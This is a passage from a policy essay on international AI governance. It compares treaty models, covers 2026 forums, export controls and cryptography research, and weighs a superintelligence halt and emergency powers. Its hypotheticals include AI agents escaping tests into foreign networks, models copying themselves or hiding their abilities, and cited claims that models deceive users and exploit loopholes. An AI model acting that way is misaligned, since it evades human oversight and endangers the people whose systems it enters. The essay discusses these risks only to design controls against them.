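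| Money | Roughly €90 million a year for technical cooperation, from voluntary contributions | $965 million for 2024–2026, from assessed contributions | No comparable fund |
| Compliance | Inspectors' governing board has found six states in breach | Nearly 99% of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals phased out | Laws in 76% of countries were satisfactory by 2022, but enforcement lagged |

The nuclear treaty has largely achieved what the strong states wanted from it. Few members have sought the bomb, and the world has nine nuclear-armed states instead of the dozens that President Kennedy's generation feared. The other members complain about what they were promised in return. Their obligations began at once and inspectors check them, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline or numerical target. The world's stock of warheads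 fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the five has disarmed, and China is adding weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The IAEA's budget has the same imbalance. Compulsory dues pay for most inspections, which the nuclear powers care about, while voluntary contributions pay for most of the technical help that poorer members want. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers also agreed to sell civilian technology to India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and opened only its civilian plants to inspection. India kept its nuclear weapons and still got the trade that the treaty's non-nuclear members had given up such weapons to get.

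Weaker states would likely resent an AI agreement that demanded inspections now and promised "access to the benefits of AI" later. The agreement should specify how many chips or hours of computing the leading state will deliver and by when. If a delivery is late, the weaker state's matching obligation should pause.

The Montreal Protocol overcame poorer states' reluctance to join. China and India at first refused, arguing that rich countries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer and should pay for the remedy. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Seven developing and seven developed countries run it, and a decision without consensus needs a majority of each group, so donors cannot set the conditions alone. The protocol also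 penalized states that stayed out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them.

The Montreal Protocol had an easier task than an AI agreement would, however, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, while a developer that delays a frontier model may have nothing comparable to sell. Compliance with the protocol also had to be monitored. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

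A fund of the same size could pay for testing capacity in many countries, but not for frontier models. The current Montreal budget averages $322 million a year. At $30,000 per chip, a year's budget would buy fewer than 11,000 advanced chips, under 1% of even the low estimate of China's stock. But equipping 100 national laboratories with 64 chips each would take about $190 million, which leaves money for staff and electricity. Help with evaluation is therefore the offer donors could most plausibly make to every weaker state.

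The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Most jurisdictions that follow the standards have no seat of their own on the task force. They comply largely because it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries as risky. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This pressure changed laws quickly. By the task force's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% a decade later, but it rated far fewer as effective in practice.

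A few governments and cloud companies could cut off countries without approved AI rules. Many countries would then copy the required law, including some with nobody to apply it. This would be a poor way to obtain incident reports, which depend on officials who know what to look for and want to help.

### Who decides, who pays and what binds

| Forum | Who decides | Who pays | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
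| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody votes on rules; two co-chairs summarise the discussion | The UN within existing resources, with help from hosts | Nothing |
| Independent International Scientific Panel | 40 experts write the report; the General Assembly appoints them | The UN within existing resources | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A council with one vote per member | China hosts it and has pledged training | The founding agreement, which sets no limits on AI models |
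| Summit series and G7 | The host sets the agenda; governments choose what to sign | Mainly the host | Political declarations only |
| Pax Silica | The US State Department coordinates | Mainly the United States | A nonbinding declaration |
| Network of government AI institutes | The institutes together | Each institute | Nothing |

The UN Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to give all 193 UN members a seat. All were invited, but 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

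Governments hoped the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would help them build capacity. In written submissions before the meeting, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs called in their summary for "capacity, not access alone" and described sustained investment as essential, but the summary doesn't commit anyone to provide it. The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues report that its mandate covers no session after that.

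The Independent International Scientific Panel has a longer mandate, of three years. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel's first report, presented in Geneva, warns that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It finds that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It attributes the gap between countries both to unequal access to AI and to unequal ability to influence how AI develops.

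The panel makes no policy recommendations, because its chairs feared that these would politicise the evidence. It gives states without a testing laboratory a source of judgement that no single government controls. But it has no inspectors, and experts who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders know little about how frontier laboratories manage risk beyond what the companies publish.

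China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only new treaty body. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Seven more, including Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University). By November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, 38 countries had signed (Yicai, 2026).

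Each member has one vote in the council, which aims for consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, as the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority", 2026). If all 38 members voted, 26 could outvote the other 12, even if China were among the 12. But equal votes in Shanghai do not change the imbalance Sytnik also describes, in which most states take part in debates about AI rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards.

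It is unclear how much the council will decide by vote. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, raises the possibility that WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. Xinhua's account of WAICO's priorities (*National Business Daily*, 2026) suggests a much looser arrangement, in which capacity-building comes first, members are free to work with others and they are promised no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. Membership on these terms is easy to accept, but it does not yet bring any safety obligation.

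The material offer is modest so far. China has pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If 100 countries shared these equally, each would get ten places a year. Experts heard by Tanner and colleagues said the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was more about appearances than clear commitments, and thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models. They also noted few African participants, but The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African states among the 29 founders, so that criticism looks mistaken.

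The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a coalition to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June summit. Washington has offered three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, up to $150 million in total, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories mainly want reassurance that the United States will not cut off access to its frontier models again, as it did with Fable 5. The coalition's declaration is nonbinding and does not provide that reassurance.

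The international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 are widely attended but have little continuity. Each host chooses the theme, and governments choose whether to sign the final statement. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris in 2025, while over 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi statement in February 2026. The G7 is smaller, and its commitments are no more binding. At its June summit in Évian, France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders and involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI companies.

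Middle powers are states with considerable resources but without a frontier AI industry that matches those of the two leading countries. They have no AI organisation of their own. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together so that they would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. The network of AI institutes is the closest they have to such an organisation, since Britain, Japan and Singapore led its joint tests. The network has produced shared methods but cannot require developers to submit models for testing.

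### Three positions in Shenzhen

The disagreement over global rules was clear at the November 2026 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members make voluntary commitments. President Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

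The best argument for the American position is that the United States would lose the most from strict global rules, while most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier developer and could vote for such rules at little loss to themselves. A global regulator might also be slow to correct a mistake, and authoritarian governments would help to run it. These are good reasons to reject a world licensing authority, but weaker reasons to reject a narrow duty to notify a country when an American agent has entered its hospital network. That country is harmed too, and it had no say over the model. Washington's suspension of Fable 5 also shows that it accepts drastic controls when it imposes them itself. It does not refuse all cooperation, either. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese account of their meeting, Trump called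 for cooperation on "super intelligence".

Xi asked APEC for development that benefits everyone and a "nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on innovation (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). China had told a UN meeting in July that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). The case for this position is that states cannot learn to manage a technology they are forbidden to buy, and that they will suspect the leading state of writing safety rules to preserve its lead. Washington strengthened that suspicion when it tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips in the week of the summit.

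China also has an interest in the conclusion, since it is the main target of those restrictions. A state could also cite a right to choose its own path as a reason to refuse foreign inspectors. George Chen of The Asia Group says in *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade* (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026) that Beijing wants to look like a partner in contrast to a more restrictive Washington. The $20 million that Xi announced for APEC's cooperation is a small amount for China to spend on that image. It comes to less than $1 million per member and is not reserved for AI.

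Other states have their own reasons for wanting access to frontier models. GCSP observes that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who can use these models and on what conditions. At the Geneva Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Asian leaders at APEC stressed fair sharing together with regulation for financial stability and cybersecurity. Their strongest argument is that an attacker with a frontier model can reach a bank in Nairobi or Dhaka, whose staff may need a comparable model to find the weakness first. Hugging Face faced this problem when leading American models refused its requests for help.

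A model that can find security weaknesses for a bank can also find them for a thief, so unconditional access would add to the danger. A leading AI state could instead guarantee named security teams supervised access for a fixed period and log what they do. This would give weaker states a practical benefit beyond attending conferences, without requiring the United States to accept a global regulator.

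### Two powers, a club or everyone

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Kenyan mobile-payment system, Kenya would fare very differently under the three main designs for an agreement.

If the United States and China reached an agreement first, Kenya might hear nothing, because neither country would have to notify it. Starting with two countries would be faster, and it would still cover most frontier training because they have about 82% of the compute added since 2022. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much without US-Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. But two powers that negotiate alone can also agree to be lenient with each other's companies or to keep other countries behind. They could reduce this danger by promising to notify any affected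 state and by publishing terms on which others could join.

A club of willing states would help Kenya if Kenya were a member. Members could set stricter rules than the whole world would accept and shut non-compliant developers out of their markets. But without the two leaders, the club would have at most 18% of the recently added compute. If only one of them joined, that would encourage the other to form its own club, which is roughly what has happened. Stanciuc reports that in August Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Kazakhstan already belonged to both, having joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

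Such competition gives weaker states bargaining power, because each camp wants members. But it is less good for safety, because a camp that requires expensive tests risks losing members to one that requires nothing. So far both camps have advertised growth and few constraints. States that stay out also take a risk. India did not join WAICO, and The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warns that the country could lose influence over the rules that emerge.

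Under universal membership, Kenya would have a right to the notice and a forum in which to complain. Many weaker states prefer this design because nobody can shut them out. But if decisions require consensus, any one of 193 governments can block them, and if decisions don't require consensus, the states that have the models may stay away. The Geneva Dialogue avoided this problem because it made no decisions.

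The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to combine the designs. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed it in 1987, and every state eventually joined. It took effect once at least 11 parties representing two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it. An AI treaty should not use the same threshold for compute, because the United States could then keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

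An agreement's duties could start at different times. Incident notices and help with evaluation could begin once 20 states of any size had joined, while limits on frontier models would begin only when both the United States and China accepted them. Kenya could then receive notices and help without waiting for the United States and China to trust each other. Those two countries could negotiate their own limits without involving 191 other governments. The early members could not compel an American company to report to them, but they could make reporting a condition of selling to their governments.

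### Signs that the bargain is failing

After each serious incident, the secretariat should check whether every country whose systems were affected was notified by the deadline, because attendance is a poor measure of inclusion. If eight countries were affected and only the three richest were notified on time, the agreement excludes the other five, even if all eight have a vote. Another sign of exclusion is that a member has to leave one forum to keep the benefits of another.

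Consultation is token when it cannot change the result. A secretariat could publish every proposal from smaller members, what became of it and why. If they made 40 proposals and none was adopted, their presence lent approval to a text others had written. Drafters could raise the number adopted by accepting minor wording changes, so the count should include only proposals that affect duties, money or votes. The second UN Dialogue will be an early test. Governments said capacity-building was their priority, and by the end of May 2027 it should be clear whether anyone has committed a sum and set a date for it.

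A leading state usually reduces its participation before it formally leaves. It sends lower-ranking officials, pays late, misses reporting deadlines or exempts its newest models. Formal withdrawal is also a real risk, since Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations in January 2026. Members can limit the damage by capping each state's share of the budget. If a state that paid 40% left, the others would have to pay 67% more to keep the same programmes. With a cap of 22%, as in the UN's regular budget, they would have to pay at most 28% more. A reserve equal to one year's spending would give them time to raise the extra money.

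Notice periods matter for the same reason. A member can leave the nuclear treaty with three months' notice, which is too short for a hospital system to replace the model it relies on. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and oblige the departing state to keep supplying the promised access during that year. It could also discourage the leading state from leaving. If it left, its companies would lose their guaranteed place in members' markets, and its government would no longer receive inspection results on its main rival's activities.

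## Responding to violations and crises without exceptional measures

A state that stays in an agreement may still break it, or appear to. The other members then have to respond fast enough to limit the harm. A second-order policy rules out emergency powers outside the law, so they need a way to tell which responses are exceptional.

### A test for exceptional measures

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that securitisation depends partly on urgency. Governments often use urgency as an excuse for going around the law, but urgency does not prove that they have done so. A frightened government can act quickly and still follow the law. A food agency that recalls poisoned milk within hours uses powers that legislators granted years earlier, and the dairy can challenge the recall in court. Exceptional measures can also last for years. The US National Security Agency began collecting Americans'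 phone records in bulk in 2001 and did so without a court's approval until 2006.

Five questions help to identify an exceptional measure:

1. Did a law from before the crisis authorise this kind of action and limit it? A law that lets ministers do "whatever is necessary" does not count.
2. Has the government stated evidence that others can check? A persuasive story is not enough.
3. Does the measure end on a set date unless somebody renews it?
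4. Can a court or another independent body overturn it?
5. Would the government treat its allies and its own companies the same way for the same conduct?

A measure is exceptional if a government justifies it by urgency or survival and acts without legal authority or without being open to any review. The questions about evidence, time limits and equal treatment help identify lawful measures that are becoming exceptional. A measure that passes all five tests, including those on legal authority and review, can still be bad policy.

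### Export controls and accusations of copying

The table applies the test to four cases from late 2026.

| Measure | Prior legal basis | Stated evidence | Time limit | Independent review | Equal application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on remote computing | Existing export law, with some claims in dispute | Published reasons | None reported | Very limited | No, American-owned companies have an exemption |
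| US accusations of copying | An accusation needs none, but a penalty would | Hard for outsiders to check | Does not apply | None reported | Six companies, all Chinese |
| China's draft export controls | Existing export law | Prevention of misuse given as one aim | None reported | Probably within the government | Unclear until officials decide on licences |
| Reported request to pause cryptography research | A request needs none, if companies are free to refuse | Mostly withheld | None reported | None reported | Unclear whether every company paused |

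The American limits address a gap in the older rules, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will supply a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other listed countries. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold in a technical unit, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

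The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, made these changes by amending regulations under a 2018 export-control act. After the previous act lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force under emergency powers, and he and his successors renewed it every year until the new act passed. An export ban issued in 2017 therefore relied on emergency powers, even if its terms were identical to those of a ban issued under ordinary law in 2019.

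The reach of the 2018 act is less certain. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Republican congressman Michael Lawler told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The House has passed Lawler's bill to cover remote access. The Bureau did not wait for the bill and regulated chip shipments according to how the buyer will use the chips. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". If the Bureau punished companies for deals that had seemed lawful when they made them, it would no longer be acting on a legal basis established beforehand.

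Review is the weakest point. The rule took effect on 19 November, while companies can still send comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security until 19 January 2027. But the Bureau may not be free to change the rule in response, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The 2018 act also exempts export controls from the law under which courts usually review agency decisions, leaving companies with little beyond constitutional claims.

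The rule also treats companies unequally. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a Malaysian company may need a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The United States can defend this on the grounds that it can more easily punish an American parent company. But Malaysia could reasonably ask for the evidence of diversion and a way to get off the list, especially since the Bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export-control status. Although the rule is ordinary law, its safeguards are poor and weaker states bear much of the burden.

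Governments can also bypass procedure to loosen a rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. For 18 months, companies had to guess which parts of the published law still applied.

In September 2026, three US agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation. The accusations were not themselves measures, but they can make people more willing to accept penalties. Most American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so distillation can break a contract. It is less clear that it breaks the law, partly because American courts have held that copyright requires a human author, which may leave those outputs unprotected. A government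 that wants to punish distillation should first have legislators define the offence, and then apply the law to American companies as well.

Copying is also hard to prove because the developer holds the account records and the accused company holds the training data. Mapmakers used to catch copiers by drawing streets that did not exist. A developer could similarly give suspicious accounts some harmless invented facts and tell a neutral examiner in advance what they are. If the rival's next model repeated 15 of 20 invented facts, that would be unlikely to be a coincidence, though the model might have learned them from text that other people had published. Showing that the Chinese government knew about the copying would require separate evidence.

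China proposed its own controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The list covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. China published a draft before the final list, which is a better procedure than the United States followed for its rule. However, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, so they bear part of the burden before the law is final. Review may be no stronger than in the United States. Under China's 2020 export-control law, a company can ask the government to reconsider a refused licence, but it cannot appeal the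 government's second decision.

Both countries can therefore restrict AI exports without an exceptional measure, and a weaker state that loses access has almost nowhere to appeal. An agreement could require each exporter to give reasons for a restriction, set a date to review it and let a joint panel hear complaints from affected countries.

### The dispute over cryptography research

On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers.

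Four days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this research, though it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports of a pause request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

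In their joint statement of 5 December, which did not mention a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks. They also plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

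In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings responsibly, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that cryptography has become strong through open research and repeated attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

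Whether a pause makes sense depends largely on how soon a rival could discover the attack alone. Suppose defenders need nine months to replace the weak systems, and a rival could steal a finished attack within six months but would need 18 months to discover one alone. Continued research would leave the systems exposed for three months, and a pause would prevent this. If the rival could discover the attack alone in six months, the systems would be exposed for three months either way, and a pause would only keep defenders from learning which systems to replace first. Outsiders do not know these times. Stronger security at the laboratories would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research, which favours Goldwasser's position if the laboratories can achieve it.

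A request that companies can freely refuse is not an exceptional measure. But VandeHei, who approves of the cooperation, also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's little-known reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, a company would find it hard to refuse an agency that can hold up its next product. Hidden vetoes over models would come close to the secrecy and unconstrained action that mark threat-based securitisation.

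Governments have good reason to keep an attack on encryption secret, but much less reason to hide the power to stop research. Legislators could let an agency halt a named line of work for 60 days, with a judge who has security clearance reviewing the order within a week. The agency could publish the number of orders every year. It might have to keep an individual order secret until defenders had replaced the vulnerable systems, because a rival could work out where to look from the research topic alone.

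Other countries use the same cryptography as the United States. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected. The agency did publish a list of encryption methods to remove, including some that websites widely use, but a bank in Nairobi would have to guess whether those were the weak ones. The United States could tell partner governments which systems to replace first without explaining the attack.

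### A graded response

When a member suspects a violation, it should start with steps that do little damage if the suspicion is wrong. Let *p* be the probability of a deliberate breach, *B* the benefit of a step if there was a deliberate breach, and *C* the damage the step does if there was not. The step is worth taking if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). The table uses illustrative values, with *B* set at 20 throughout.

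| Step | What happens | Who authorises it | Time | *C* | Lowest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One government asks another about an event | Any member | Reply within 24 hours | 1 | 5% |
| Consultation | Engineers from both sides compare records | Any member | Meeting within 3 days | 2 | 9% |
| Technical visit | Inspectors examine a named site | A panel of three | Within 14 days | 5 | 20% |
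| Suspension of benefits | Members stop deliveries, access or inspection reports | Two-thirds of members, without the accused | 60 days, renewable | 20 | 50% |
| Restrictions authorised in advance | Members bar named models from their markets or stop chip shipments | The same vote, after the panel finds a breach | 180 days, renewable | 60 | 75% |

Suppose a Chilean power company finds an AI agent in its network. The traffic comes from a data centre in Malaysia where a Chinese company rents servers. The power company can block the traffic and disconnect the affected computers at once, because it can defend its own network without accusing anyone. Establishing who is to blame then becomes much less urgent.

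Chile puts the chance of a deliberate breach at 10%, which justifies a query and a consultation but not a visit. China replies that it is still checking, then misses the next deadline. If guilty governments miss such deadlines 60% of the time and innocent ones 20%, Chile should raise its estimate to 25%. The panel can now approve a visit. Malaysia consented to such visits when it joined.

If the inspectors find complete records of an agent escaping from a test, the case may end there. Suppose an accident would leave such records 70% of the time, and a company that deliberately broke the rules would manage to forge them 10% of the time. The estimated probability of a deliberate breach then falls to about 4.5%, which is too low even for a query, and the company files an ordinary incident report. If the records for that night are missing instead, which happens in half of deliberate breaches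 and a tenth of accidents, the estimate rises to about 63%. Members could then suspend benefits but not impose restrictions.

No government knows these percentages. But if officials write down before a visit which results would raise or lower their suspicion, they will find it harder to treat every result as proof of guilt.

### When the strongest party breaks the agreement

Suppose inspectors prove that the United States broke a promise to declare a large training run and let a company finish it. Even with proof, the other members may be unable to punish the United States without hurting themselves more than they hurt it. For example, if Kenya's hospitals run on American models, Kenya will not vote for a penalty that cuts off its access to those models.

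Small states also have difficulty enforcing World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings against large ones. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead. More than a decade later, it had not done so. Brazil, a middle power with a much larger market, did better after winning a case over American cotton subsidies. When it prepared retaliation worth $829 million, partly against intellectual property, the United States agreed to pay Brazilian cotton farmers $147 million a year, and it settled the case in 2014 for another $300 million.

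Members of an AI agreement should prepare responses that do them little harm. They could take delivery of chips a year early, so that they could suspend their own obligations without running short. They could stop sending the United States inspection reports on China, which are probably the benefit it values most. They could also agree that their governments will never buy a model trained in an undeclared run. Hospitals could then keep using the developer's older models, and the developer could lose a lot of sales if the European Union joined in.

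China would have the strongest response, since it could match the American training run. The agreement could allow China one run of the same size, as long as China declared it and opened it to inspection. This would remove the American advantage without ending the agreement, but it would also leave the world with two dangerous models instead of one. Members should allow this only if the United States refused to submit its model for testing or to stop using it.

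The strongest state can also disable the review. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases. A panel on AI should fill empty seats by lot from a list agreed in advance, so that a state expecting to lose cannot leave it without a quorum. Even then, the United States could ignore the verdict. The other members would have a public finding and several ways to reduce what it gains from the breach, but they could not force it to comply.

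### The case for a halt

Some dangers may be too fast or irreversible to handle without exceptional measures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that developers do not program a model's goals but train it in a way that nobody fully understands, and that current models already deceive users and exploit loopholes despite their makers' efforts. A superintelligent model with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

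They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Nuclear regulators impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are judgements and could be far off, but the argument would still hold if the probability were much lower.

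The graded-response formula supports them. If *B* rises from 20 to 6,000 because a step might save everyone, a 1% probability is enough to justify restrictions that do damage of 60. When the stakes are this high, the distinction between a query and a sanction almost disappears, and waiting for proof looks reckless.

Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new run of that size would be prohibited. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Existing models could stay in use during the halt, which could last for decades.

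The largest data centre of June 2025 could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 23 hours, so it would reach a limit of 10²⁴ in about two hours and 20 minutes. If a government sent a query when the run began, the run would end more than 21 hours before the reply arrived. This is why Scher and colleagues want authorities to find and monitor the chips beforehand.

A halt need not be exceptional. States could negotiate it openly, ratify it as a treaty and apply the same limits to everyone, much as they did when they banned ozone-depleting chemicals. But parts of the proposal by Scher and colleagues look exceptional. It has no fixed end date, and its governing executive council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect reluctant states to join for security and access to AI, or under economic sanctions. If these measures fail, their proposal would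 have the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence. If that meant sabotage or force against a country that had never agreed to the halt, it would be exceptional under almost any definition.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would give up useful AI, create some risk of authoritarian control and surrender the American lead. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The case for a halt depends on whether it would remove more danger than it added. If it cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 4% but created a 2% risk of an equally terrible war, it would still be worth having. People who think that AI companies can keep models under control, or that secret projects would simply replace public ones, will estimate these risks differently and reject the halt.

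### Emergency powers agreed in advance

States can prepare to respond quickly to a crisis. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020. Nobody had to declare an emergency, because the exchanges had published the trigger and the length of the pause years before.

An AI agreement could set out in advance how states must respond to two or three events, such as finding an undeclared training run in progress or a model that has copied itself to outside computers. The host state would have to cut power to the named cluster within an hour. The shutdown would end after 72 hours unless members renewed it, and a panel would review it within a week. If the alarm proved false, a common fund would compensate the operator, which would make states less reluctant to act on weak evidence.

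Each renewal of emergency powers should be harder to obtain than the last. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%, and courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid. In the United States, a president can renew a national emergency with a signature. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than four decades later.

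Powers like these satisfy the test, but they would fail against a danger that nobody had listed. A model that hides its abilities may give no signal, whereas a stock exchange can measure a 7% fall in prices. Some events would also be over before a person could respond. Automatic shutdowns would be faster, but they would produce more false alarms, and after several of these, operators would be tempted to disconnect them.

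The objection that a failure could be irreversible is harder still to answer. If one truly dangerous case arose each year and the emergency powers stopped 99% of them, the chance of at least one failure over 30 years would be about 26%. That risk would be far too high if a failure meant extinction, even though the same record would be excellent for preventing power cuts. Anyone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger should therefore regard emergency powers as a stopgap while states negotiate a halt. Scher and colleagues themselves propose reaching their full agreement in stages.

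An emergency power over the strongest state also depends on that state's own officials. No foreign panel can cut the electricity to a computing cluster in Virginia, for example. Congress would have to write the duty to shut it down into American law, with penalties for an operator who ignored it, so that an official who received the panel's notice could act without waiting for the president. Even then, a president determined to keep the cluster running might order the official to leave it on.
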